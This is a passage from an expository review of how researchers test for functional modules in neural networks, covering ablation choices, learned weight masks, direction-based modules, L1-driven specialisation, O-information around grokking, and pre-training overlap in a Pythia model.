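Recorded activity can suggest that a group of hidden units performs a subtask, but testing this requires changing the network. The usual method is ablation, in which one disables units, weights or directions in activity and then measures what the network can no longer do.

### Where the errors fall

The simplest retina network has one unit for L, one for R, and an output unit that outputs yes if their total is at least 1.5. Fixing the left unit at 1, so that it always signals an object, makes the output depend only on R. The network then errs on the 64 patterns with an object only on the right, and its accuracy falls to 75 per cent. Fixing the right unit at 1 also lowers accuracy to 75 per cent, but the errors fall on the patterns with an object only on the left. An investigator can therefore tell the modules apart by which patterns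 the network gets wrong, but not by its overall accuracy.

One can measure this difference with a separate test for each subtask. The left test uses the 128 patterns with an object on the right, for which the correct answer is L. The right test uses the 128 patterns with an object on the left, for which the correct answer is R. With the left unit fixed at 1, the network scores 50 per cent on the left test, no better than guessing, and 100 per cent on the right test. With the right unit fixed at 1, the scores are reversed.

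This pattern is called a double dissociation, in which disabling one part harms only the first function and disabling another part harms only the second. Either half alone would be weaker evidence, because if damage harms performance only on the left test, the left subtask may be harder and more sensitive to any damage.

The 64-unit network, which recognises whole patterns, shows no double dissociation between these tests. Each unit recognises a pattern with objects on both sides, and all such patterns belong to both tests, so switching off any group of units lowers both scores equally. Ablation can thus distinguish two networks that give identical answers when intact.

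The result depends on which functions the investigator compares. If we split the 64 units into any two groups of 32, switching off one group makes the network miss that group's 32 patterns and no others. Arbitrary groups would show a perfect double dissociation between "recognising the first 32 patterns" and "recognising the other 32". This matters because many experiments on image classifiers measure damage class by class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), for example, reports that some single units matter for overall accuracy and others only for one class, but units that matter for one class need not do a subtask.

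### What to put in place of the lost activity

Whether a test detects a module can depend on the value that replaces the module's activity. The table shows the two-unit network's accuracy when different values replace the left unit's activity.

| Replacement | All patterns | Left test | Right test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 ("object") | 75% | 50% | 100% |
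| 0 ("no object") | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| The unit's activity on a random pattern | 75% | 50% | 75% |

Setting the left unit to 0 makes the network answer no to everything, so the unit seems necessary for both subtasks. If it signalled NOT L instead, 0 would mean "object" and the double dissociation would reappear. Training on the labels can produce either sign, so the result of setting units to zero can depend on which one the network happened to learn.

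*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that there is in general no reason to expect zero to be neutral. A popular alternative, mean ablation, replaces the activity with its average over a set of inputs. In the retina network the average is 0.5, which brings the total to 1.5 when there is an object on the right. Mean ablation then has the same effect as "object" if the threshold is slightly below 1.5, and the same effect as "no object" if it is slightly above. The intact network performs perfectly with either threshold.

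Resample ablation uses the activity from another input, as in the last row of the table. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation keep a network closer to its usual range of activity but delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If all those inputs have an object on the left, resampling the left unit changes nothing.

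*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that leaves the lowest error as the replacement value. A replacement can do harm by removing information or by sending the rest of the network a misleading signal, which the paper calls spoofing. The best constant minimizes spoofing. In the balanced retina task, 0 and 1 are equally good, so the lowest-error rule doesn't determine which to use. If the two sides agree in 90 per cent of images, replacing with 1 causes errors in 5 per cent of them and replacing with 0 in 45 per cent, so the rule gives 1, which reveals the module.

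When a module has several units, changing them together can create a state that never occurs normally. In the 16-unit network, at most one left unit is normally on at a time. If the investigator switches on all eight, the network outputs yes for all 256 patterns. To signal an object, the investigator has to turn on exactly one left unit. Copying the activity of all eight from the same pattern guarantees a state that does occur, whereas resampling each unit separately does not.

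### Spare units and selective units

Ablating one unit at a time can miss a module with redundant units, just as relay information can. In the AND network with two left copies and a threshold of 1.25, disabling either copy causes no errors, but disabling both makes the network useless. Testing every pair of units would reveal this, but a layer of 64 units has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. A more practical test, used by Hod and colleagues, is to disable whole clusters and compare the damage with that from disabling random groups of the same size.

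Investigators who disable only the units that respond selectively to certain stimuli can miss the units whose loss does the most harm. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) studied two types of image classifier in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting non-selective units significantly reduced it. The selective units were still useful, since networks with both kinds performed better.

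### Learning which weights a subtask needs

Ablation requires a candidate module to disable. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) presents a method of searching for one, given a subtask. The method selects weights instead of units, because two functions can use the same units but different weights.

1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
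2. Give each weight i an adjustable number lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + exp(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9.
3. For each batch of examples from the subtask, draw several random masks with these probabilities. Set the weights that a mask drops to zero and measure the error.
4. Adjust the numbers lᵢ by gradient descent to reduce the error plus a penalty, α Σᵢ lᵢ. The penalty pushes out weights that the subtask doesn't need.
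5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above one half.

The mask either keeps a weight or removes it, because rescaling weights could make the network compute something new. If the penalty strength α is too low, unneeded weights stay in and modules seem to overlap more than they do. If α is too high, the mask removes weights that the subtask needs. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the full task and raise α until accuracy starts to fall, then reduce it slightly.

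A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses a module if it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function. To test for specialisation, one can train a mask on one of two functions and try the masked network on both. Inverting the mask then removes exactly the weights it had kept. If those weights serve only the first function, the network should lose that function and retain the other.

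The researchers tested feedforward networks on arithmetic with two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. In one task, the network used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, with an extra input to select the operation. In the other, it performed two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. Intact networks were almost perfect on both tasks. The table shows their accuracy after the researchers removed the weights in one mask.

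| Weights removed | Accuracy on the first function | Accuracy on the second function |
|---|---|---|
| Mask for addition | 13% (addition) | 69% (multiplication) |
| Mask for multiplication | 20% (addition) | 17% (multiplication) |
| Mask for a + b | 20% (a + b) | 94% (c + d) |
| Mask for c + d | 92% (a + b) | 21% (c + d) |

Addition and multiplication dissociated in only one direction, partly because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights and the two functions shared many weights in the first and last layers. The network still showed some specialisation. With only the weights in the addition mask, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

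The two additions showed a clear double dissociation, but this counts as a failure of reuse, because the network had learned the same operation twice. To check that masks could detect sharing, the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so the hidden layers could not distinguish the two. The masks for the hidden layers then overlapped almost completely.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. The two halves of a retina network have separate inputs, so separate left and right modules would be unsurprising. They would not show that the difference between the questions caused the network to separate the subtasks.

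A single output makes the masks harder to interpret. If an investigator trains a mask for L on the patterns with an object on the right and leaves the output threshold at 1.5, the right unit still has to contribute its 1 for the total to reach the threshold. The masks for L and R would then both contain parts of both modules, even in a perfectly divided network.

The researchers also studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they trained a mask on the other nine classes but kept the connections to the missing class's output. In a small convolutional network, accuracy fell by 40 to 60 per cent on the missing class but little on the others. The masked network misclassified airplanes, for instance, as birds or ships, which often share a blue background. Weights can be specific to a class even when units are not, so this result need not conflict with the finding of Hod and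 colleagues that damage to clusters of units was rarely concentrated in particular classes. Training on nine classes also favours masks that suppress the tenth output, so some of the drop may reflect suppression instead of the loss of weights used only for the tenth class.

A mask could find a module that the original network did not use, because choosing connections can produce an accurate classifier even from random weights. To test for this, Csordás and colleagues applied a mask to only the early or only the late layers and left the rest of the network intact. Accuracy usually fell only a little, which suggests that the masked layers still produced signals the other layers could use. The exception was a large network trained on the two additions, whose accuracy fell more when its early layers were masked.

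A mask may not contain every part of the network that can do the subtask. In another test, the researchers removed the hidden-layer weights that one addition used and left the first and last layers intact. The networks still got about 90 per cent of answers right on both additions, so they contained spare subnetworks. If removing a module doesn't reduce accuracy, the network may therefore still have been using it.

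### Two modules with a known division

Béna and Goodman compared several tests of specialisation on the pairs of recurrent modules described earlier, each of which saw one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The researchers used three measures:

- Probing trains a new network to identify each digit from one module's activity.
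- Ablation trains a readout to identify the digits from both modules, then blanks one module and measures the loss of accuracy on each digit.
- Correlation measures how similar a module's activity is for pairs of inputs that share one digit, compared with pairs in general.

Each measure gives a score M for every module and digit. The researchers rescale it to (M − b)/(1 − b), where b is the baseline, such as 10 per cent for guessing a digit. A module's specialisation is its rescaled score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's is

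F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

where F₀ and F₁ are the values for the two modules. If a probe identifies each module's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 46 per cent of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.4, and F is 0.5.

All three measures gave the result described earlier, with strong specialisation only when the modules were almost disconnected. Q is about 0.48 with 10 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, and about 0.50, the maximum, with one.

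The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all test what a module's activity contains, not whether the network relies on it. Even the ablation measure uses a newly trained readout instead of the network's own answer. In an earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman found that a retrained readout could identify digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random. High probing accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that training created a module. When modules have separate inputs and almost no connections between them, neither can contain much information about the other's digit, whatever it has learned, so the weak specialisation at moderate connectivity is more informative than the strong specialisation at extreme sparsity.

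In other designs, both modules received both digits, so separate inputs could not explain a division. Some specialisation still appeared, mainly when the modules were so small that neither could identify both digits alone. A common readout and a narrow layer before the output increased specialisation, while strong correlation between the digits prevented it. When the modules had separate outputs and the more confident one gave the answer, one module often gave every answer while the other supplied context. The measures gave such networks low scores, although their modules also divide the labour.

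Specialisation also changed within a single run, falling in densely connected networks as soon as the modules began to communicate. Feedforward networks have no time steps, but their signals can mix from one layer to the next, so a test in one layer may miss a division that exists in another.

The 2025 version of the study also cites warnings from neuroscience that single-lesion experiments can mislead, and so can double dissociations based on them. Combining several tests is safer if they don't all rest on the same assumption.

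### Modules that are directions in activity

All the tests of units so far could miss a module that doesn't correspond to any group of units. Suppose two hidden units have activities u = (L + R)/2 and v = (L − R)/2. In the next layer, one unit recovers L by switching on if u + v is at least 0.4, and another recovers R by switching on if u − v is at least 0.4. Setting either u or v to zero lowers the network's accuracy on both L and R to 75 per cent. But if only the direction that carries L is removed, accuracy on L falls to 50 per cent and accuracy on R stays at 100 per cent.

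Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such directions with a learned matrix Q, which turns a layer's activity h into new coordinates z = Qh. (This Q is unrelated to Newman's measure.) One block of coordinates is for function A, another is for function B, and a third holds the remainder. They compare three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units.
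- A rotation allows each coordinate to mix many units but keeps the directions at right angles.
- A general invertible map also allows directions that are not at right angles, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the activity.

Training chooses the matrix so that a simple readout from block A can perform function A, and likewise for B. The researchers then set one block to zero, convert the coordinates back into unit activities and let the network continue. They summarise the damage with a double dissociation index:

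DDI = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss)

The intended losses are the drops in accuracy on A when block A is missing and on B when block B is missing. The unintended losses are the drops in accuracy on the other function in each case. In the two-unit example, disabling units gives an index of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while disabling the directions for L and R gives 0.5, the maximum when guessing is right half the time.

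The main experiment trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 tasks. It compared a task that required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that required reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks of tanh units, choosing units by how much their activity varied in each task gave an index of 0.00, and searching for a better grouping gave only 0.08. A rotation raised the index to 0.37, and a general linear map raised it to 0.47.

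In networks of softplus units, a smooth relative of ReLU whose activity is always positive, units alone gave 0.59. This fits the earlier theory and experiments in which a lower limit of zero on activity encouraged separate units. A rotation gave 0.73 and a general linear map 0.70. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least 0.73, and the search evidently doesn't always find it. The 0.08 for tanh units is likewise the score of the best grouping the search found, which may not be the best possible.

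Measures computed unit by unit can therefore give a false negative, especially for tanh networks. In the two-unit example with an AND output, u has 0.5 bits of relay information about L and 0.5 bits about R, and v has none, so the network appears to have no separate modules. But if relay information is calculated for the directions u + v and u − v, one has 0.5 bits about L and the other has 0.5 bits about R. An investigator can apply the same measures to learned coordinates, but must then show that learning the coordinates did not create the division.

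### Could the learned map create the separation?

The matrix is invertible, so it changes nothing in the network until the investigator sets coordinates to zero. But there are so many possible directions that training might find some that produce a double dissociation in any network. The procedure also kept whichever version of each map scored best on an approximation of the index, although the final scores came from 500 new trials per task.

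Saha and colleagues ran several controls. For pairs of tasks that shared most of their computation, the highest index was about 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks, even with the most favourable settings for a linear map. In a second experiment, each input contained noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal told the network which to report, much like the gate described earlier, which passes on either L or R. Across ten tanh networks, maps trained on the true answers averaged an index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

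These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the result, but they don't show that the division is complete or unique. Removing the motion coordinates reduced accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 per cent and on colour to 84 per cent, and removing the colour coordinates had roughly the reverse effect. But removing the remaining coordinates lowered both accuracies to about 72 per cent, so the network also relied on activity outside the two blocks.

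The same networks show why finding information about a subtask isn't enough to identify a module. The single direction that best predicted the motion evidence explained 77 per cent of its variance, and the best direction for the colour evidence explained 76 per cent. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks might not use these directions, or they might hold the same information elsewhere.

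For feedforward image models, the evidence is less direct. Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate an image's content from its artistic style, then checked which images were close together in each block of coordinates. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's neighbours shared its style about 16 times as often in the style block as in the content block. The ratio was about 7 when the map was a rotation and 1.1 when it was a permutation. With shuffled labels, it stayed near 1. The method also did not separate an image's content from the digit it showed, which is the correct result because the content determines the digit.

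These results show that content and style can be read from different directions, but not that the network uses those directions for different functions. The researchers suggest removing the content block and testing whether object recognition suffers while texture judgements remain intact. They ran such ablations only in the recurrent networks.

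## When in training do modules appear?

Most of the tests described so far examine a network after training. Repeating a measurement on copies saved during training shows when a division into modules forms, which can help identify its cause. If a penalty on the weights creates the modules, they should become clearer as the penalty changes the weights. A division that exists before the first update must have another source, such as the inputs, the wiring or the measurement method.

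### Five arithmetic rules in one network

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained feedforward networks to apply five arithmetic rules to the same pair of numbers, a and b. Each number has seven bits, so there are 14 inputs. Three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units lead to 35 outputs, seven for each rule. The outputs should give the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The design reserves no hidden units for any particular rule. The training error includes a penalty on the weights, usually the L1 penalty, which is proportional to their absolute size. Each condition had 30 trained networks.

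To find out which rules a weight affects, they set it to zero and measured the average squared change in each rule's seven outputs. They divided this by the average squared size of those outputs to put the rules on a common scale. For each rule, they selected the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest scaled change, leaving out any whose removal had almost no effect.

The modularity score M measures how far the effects of the selected weights are concentrated on single rules. Let Vᵣᵢ be the scaled effect of weight i on rule r, or zero if the weight is not among those selected for that rule. Let tᵢ be the sum of these effects over all R rules. Then

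zᵢ = (Σᵣ (Vᵣᵢ/tᵢ)² − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R)

M = Σᵢ tᵢzᵢ / Σᵢ tᵢ

The value of z is 1 for a weight that affects only one rule, 0.375 for one that affects two rules equally and no others, and 0 for one that affects all five equally. M is the average of z over the weights, and weights with larger effects count for more.

M can overstate specialisation. A weight that is barely inside the top quarter for one rule and barely outside it for the other four gets a z of 1, although it affects all five about equally. M is also undefined when there is only one rule. A retina classifier has only one output, so R is 1 and the formula divides by zero. To use M there, an investigator would first have to replace the rules with separate measurements for each subtask.

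### How specialisation grew

Shi and colleagues saved each network every 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) until epoch 5,000. For each saved copy, they used derivatives to approximate the effect of removing each weight. They calculated M separately for the weights leading into each of the three hidden layers.

At a penalty strength of 5, the median M in the deepest block rose from 0.516 at epoch 1,000 to 0.883 at epoch 5,000. A weight with a z of 0.88 might have 95 per cent of its effect on one rule, with the rest spread evenly over the others. Without a penalty, M increased only modestly and ended at 0.277 in the same block. With a strength of 1 it ended at 0.481. (These strengths are five times the coefficients used in training, so a strength of 5 means a coefficient of 1.)

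Raising the strength from 5 to 10 made the division appear earlier but no clearer in the end. M in the deepest block was already 0.731 at epoch 1,000 and reached 0.874 at epoch 5,000. M levelled off at intermediate values in the second block and stayed comparatively low in the first.

The division therefore sharpened over thousands of epochs, at least at strength 5. How it began is less clear, because the first measurement came after a thousand epochs. Measuring M before training would help clarify this and would show how much of the 0.277 comes from the selection rule.

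### Testing the selected weights

The researchers also tested whether the weights selected for a rule were enough to compute it. They removed all the other weights and compared the remaining network's accuracy with the full network's. With a penalty of strength 5, the selected weights made up far less than a quarter of the total, but accuracy on their rule stayed close to the full network's. Without a penalty, they made up nearly a quarter, and accuracy fell more. Accuracy here is the share of correct bits, not of completely correct answers, so random guesses score about half.

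The reduced networks did worse on the other four rules. This would happen in any network, although Shi and colleagues treat it as evidence of specialisation. The weights that lead to the multiplication outputs, for example, can't affect the addition outputs, so they score zero for addition and the procedure removes them all when it extracts the addition part. The multiplication outputs then depend only on their biases and give the same answer for every input. Some bits will still be right, such as the second-lowest bit of a square, which is always 0. M is better evidence because it shows specialisation within the hidden layers.

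Similar tests on logical rules, pairs of digit images and a small transformer gave similar results. In these settings too, a selected part can perform its rule, but its poor performance on other rules has the same explanation as in the earlier tests.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave one rule five times its usual weight in the training error. Favoring ab or a(a + b) improved accuracy on all five rules, while favoring either square improved accuracy on that square but reduced it on the other rules. Favoring a + b made the network worse at every rule, including addition. Larger gains on the favored rule tended to come with more selected weights for it (a correlation of 0.78 over 150 pairs of networks). However, the other rules often gained weights too, so the network wasn't just reassigning weights from one rule to another.

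### Why L1 and L2 penalties differ

The L2 penalty, or weight decay, pushes each weight towards zero with a force proportional to its size, so the push vanishes as the weight approaches zero. The L1 penalty pushes with the same force however small the weight is.

Suppose the error is lowest when a weight w equals c, and grows as ½(w − c)². With an added L1 penalty of 0.2|w|, the best weight is c − 0.2 if c is above 0.2, and exactly 0 if c is between 0 and 0.2. With an L2 penalty of 0.2w² instead, the best weight is c/1.4.

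| Best weight without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

L1 removes the weaker connection, while L2 keeps it a tenth as strong as the other. If the two connections serve different rules, only L1 leaves the unit with a single rule.

L1 regularisation penalises mixing even when the sum of the squared weights stays the same. If a unit's weights change from 1 and 0 to about 0.71 each, the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to about 1.41.

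The experiments fit this explanation. At strength 5, L1 and a penalty on the square roots of the absolute weights both produced small, specialised parts. With L2, the parts were larger and less accurate, and M was lower in the deeper blocks. But penalties set to the same strength don't push equally hard on the weights. On a weight of 0.05, L2 pushes only a tenth as hard as L1, so some of the difference may come from how hard the penalties push rather than from their form.

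Shi and colleagues also prove that L1 can identify exactly the right features for each task in a linear model. The proof requires that the relevant features have large enough effects, the noise is small, and the irrelevant features are not too strongly correlated with the relevant ones. To apply the proof to a trained network, they assume that the network behaves almost linearly for small changes, and they present the result only as a possible explanation.

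### Why the early layers stay shared

Four of the five rules depend on a and four depend on b, so the same early features can be useful for several rules. Shi and colleagues suggest that the early features are also too strongly correlated for the penalty to assign them to separate rules, and that later layers make them easier to distinguish.

A weight's position also matters, because a weight in the first block can influence all 35 outputs through the later layers, while one in the third block affects only the outputs that its unit connects to. Once the penalty has removed most of a unit's outgoing weights, the weights leading into that unit can affect only a few rules. Without the penalty, depth made almost no difference to the final M, which was 0.278 in the first block and 0.277 in the third.

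The retina task would probably produce the opposite order. Its subtasks have separate inputs and a common output, so weights can specialise in one side in the early layers and should specialise less where the answers merge. The networks that Qian and colleagues trained on functions with separate inputs specialised from the first layer. A search for retina modules only in the deepest layers, where Shi and colleagues found the most specialisation, could easily miss them.

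Specialised weights do not necessarily make units easier to cluster by correlation. In the first hidden layer, correlations near zero became more common at strength 1. At higher strengths, the deeper layers had more intermediate correlations, even though M was highest there.

### Joining extracted parts

Since a(a + b) = a² + ab, a network could compute the fifth rule from simpler ones. Shi and colleagues tested this by connecting the parts they had extracted without retraining them. Each part was a copy of the network that kept only the weights selected for one rule.

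In the first arrangement, the addition part received a and b. The researchers rounded its outputs to seven bits and passed them, together with a, to the multiplication part. In the second, the square part computed a², the multiplication part computed ab, and the addition part added the results. Keeping only seven bits at each step introduces no error, because the last seven bits of a sum or product depend only on the last seven bits of the numbers being added or multiplied.

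Both arrangements worked, and the first was slightly more accurate on average. At strengths 5 and 10, they matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on the fifth rule. This is possible because the full network makes errors on that rule and may have learned the simpler rules better.

The result shows that the parts still compute something useful after most weights are removed. It doesn't show that this kind of reuse requires modules, because it also worked without a penalty, though with larger parts. The complete network already has outputs for addition and multiplication, so one could presumably run it twice in the same way without extracting anything. The researchers specified the order of the steps and the signals passed between them, so the result also doesn't show that the original network calculated a(a + b) from its addition and multiplication parts.

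### Synergy during delayed generalisation

Some networks fit their training examples long before they suddenly improve on new ones, a pattern called grokking. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) looked for changes among the hidden units around the time of this improvement. Their networks learned modular addition, here the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. Each network had one hidden layer of 250 ReLU units and trained on 40 per cent of the possible pairs of a and b. The researchers trained five networks for each setting.

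The researchers used the O-information (positive for redundancy, negative for synergy). To make the calculation feasible, they first grouped the 250 units into ten clusters with similar activity. They then searched all combinations of clusters for the lowest O-information, which they call the synergy of the network, and the highest, which they call its redundancy. With a weak weight decay of 0.1, they distinguished five phases:

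1. Feature learning: synergy is low and redundancy is high.
2. Emergence: synergy rises rapidly as redundancy falls, and the most synergistic combination includes more clusters.
3. Divergence: both fall, and that combination shrinks.
4. Delayed emergence: both rise rapidly.
5. Decoupling: synergy falls, redundancy rises, and accuracy on new examples improves.

With a weight decay of 2, emergence led directly to decoupling and the peak in synergy was higher. Networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 never generalised, and their synergy was lower. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy may predict later generalisation, but say that confirming this requires more models and statistical tests.

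The measurements don't fully support the names of the phases. "Emergence" implies that the network is forming a group of units that can generalise, but a rise in synergy can't identify such a group. Clustering similar units first also hides redundancy among them. The researchers estimated entropy with the same Gaussian method as in their 2022 study of digit classifiers. This method misses synergy that doesn't show up in pairwise correlations.

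The researchers tested more directly whether the synergistic units matter. They took the most synergistic combination of units from the emergence phase, set all other units to zero and trained only that combination. With a weight decay of 2, this smaller network generalised in fewer epochs than the original. But the units left out of the combination also learned the task when trained without it, and the researchers concede that the contrast was "not that large". A layer of 250 units may have enough spare capacity for either set to learn modular addition.

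### Does generalisation bring synergy or redundancy?

Riedl and Rosas predict that the hidden layer moves from redundancy to synergy when a network begins to generalize. They argue that when the answer is synergistic, as with XOR, changing one weight at a time hardly reduces the error, so training has little to guide it and initially favors redundant features. Synergistic features appear only once several weights have reached a useful combination.

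They would consider the prediction confirmed if the O-information of the hidden layer changes from positive to negative during the jump in accuracy on new examples, and if a penalty on the O-information delays that change. They would consider it false if the O-information changes smoothly along with training accuracy. These conditions don't cover some outcomes, such as an abrupt change well before the jump.

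Riedl and Rosas cite Clauw and colleagues' results as partial support. The early exchange of redundancy for synergy fits the prediction, but the timing is wrong because accuracy on new examples rose during decoupling, when synergy was falling and redundancy was rising. Clauw and colleagues also rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, so their curves do not show whether or when the O-information of the whole layer changed sign.

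*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues, 2025) reports a move towards redundancy instead. The classifier distinguished dresses, sneakers and bags in images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. It used a matrix product state rather than a feedforward network of the kind discussed here. This method from quantum physics replaces one very large table of weights with a chain of small ones, one for each pixel. Training sweeps back and forth along the chain.

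The O-information among the three class scores started strongly negative and jumped to a positive value at about the eighth or ninth sweep, when accuracy improved. On satellite images of cropland, olive trees and vines, where the classifier did poorly on new examples, the O-information changed at about the 46th sweep but stayed negative.

This is only loosely a case of grokking. Training accuracy on the clothing images levelled off near 70 per cent, so the classifier did not first memorise its examples. Accuracy on new images was about 90 per cent for sneakers but below 10 per cent for bags.

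A perfect classifier can have negative O-information, although Pomarico and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign of successful learning. Suppose three classes are equally common, and on each image the correct score is 1 and the others are 0. Any two scores then determine the third, and the O-information is −0.42 bits. The positive value may therefore partly reflect the classifier's errors. For example, if the score for bags mainly follows the difference between dresses and sneakers, all three scores carry the same information.

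The disagreement about the direction of the change is hard to interpret because the studies use different variables.

| Source | Variables | Around the improvement on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clauw and colleagues | selected combinations of ten hidden clusters | synergy peaks before it and falls during it |
| Riedl and Rosas (prediction) | the hidden layer | positive to negative during it |
| Pomarico and colleagues | three class scores | negative to positive during it |

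Both directions could occur in the same network. If three units in a late hidden layer encode L, R and L XOR R, their O-information is −1 bit. If three output units all copy L XOR R, their O-information is +1 bit. Redundancy among the outputs therefore does not refute the prediction about hidden units. A fair test would measure both layers of one network throughout training, with an estimator that can detect XOR.

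Even then, a change in the sign of the hidden units' O-information would not show that modules had appeared, because the sign is the same in both hand-built AND networks.

### A division that precedes learning

*Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) suggests that part of the division exists before training. Li and Li trained a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters from scratch and measured it after every update, each using about two million tokens (words or parts of words). The layers they examined contain 98,304 units.

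The researchers used 14 tasks, each made of pairs of prompts that differ in one place and require different continuations. For example, "this" calls for a singular noun and "these" for a plural one. They scored each unit by multiplying the change in its activity between the two prompts by the effect of that activity on the model's preference for one answer over the other. For each task, they grouped the 983 highest-scoring units, 1 per cent of the total.

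Before the first update, the groups for regular nouns (such as "chair") and irregular nouns (such as "mouse") already shared 15.3 per cent of their units. Random groups would share 1 per cent. Li and Li instead use a baseline of 4.2 per cent, which is the overlap of these two groups with the group for a third version of the task, where an adjective comes before the noun. The overlap between the regular and irregular groups is about 3.6 times this baseline.

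The initial overlap probably comes from the prompts. The regular and irregular versions use the same words in the same places, so they should affect many of the same random units. The overlap can't consist of modules that solve the tasks, because a model with random weights can't perform any of them. Li and Li likewise write that there are no circuits to describe at this point, only a statistical alignment between the inputs, the random features and the output.

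The low baseline may have a similar explanation. The scores use activity at the last word of the prompt. Without an adjective, one prompt ends in "this" and the other in "these". With an adjective, both prompts end in the same word, so first-layer units may have no difference to respond to. Indeed, no first-layer unit scored above zero in the adjective version, while the other two versions had about 40 per cent of their groups in that layer. However, inserting a random word did not have this effect on the first layer, and Li and Li leave the cause open.

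The overlap between the regular and irregular groups then grew in two jumps. In one training run, it stayed between 13 and 16 per cent until step 17, then rose by 6.7 percentage points between steps 18 and 19 and by another 15.4 points between steps 79 and 80. Afterwards it was between 53 and 61 per cent. The other run had jumps at about the same stages. The learning rate was increasing throughout, but the size of the jumps did not follow it closely.

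The tasks' groups overlapped from the start, but most of the units in the overlap changed during training. Only 10 to 22 per cent of the units in a task's group at step 85 had belonged to it at step 1. In one run, 2,303 units were shared at some point, and 1,124 of them entered or left the shared set at least three times. Only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80. The initial state therefore predicted which tasks would share units much better than it predicted which units they would share.

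The initial pattern may have determined where sharing could grow, but sharing didn't grow without learning. The clear jumps occurred only in the language tasks, where the model was improving. The model wasn't improving on the physical-reasoning tasks, and their overlap with each other stayed close to their overlap with other domains, apart from a brief rise for two tasks.

Overlap between similar tasks can also grow during training without an equal increase in their separation from different tasks. Measured as a fraction of all the units in either group, the overlap between regular and irregular nouns grew from about 0.075 to 0.37. The overlap between grammar and physics tasks also grew, from 0.06 to 0.18, so separation increased much less than the noun figures alone suggest.

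This account is compatible with the results from Shi and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. M could rise during training even if the rules' outputs already depended partly on different weights before training. Measuring M in an untrained network would show how much of the division existed by then.

The evidence for a pre-existing division also comes from only two training runs of one language model, and from one grammatical construction. Li and Li did not disable the groups at successive training steps, so they can't say when disabling a group would first have harmed its own tasks more than other tasks.
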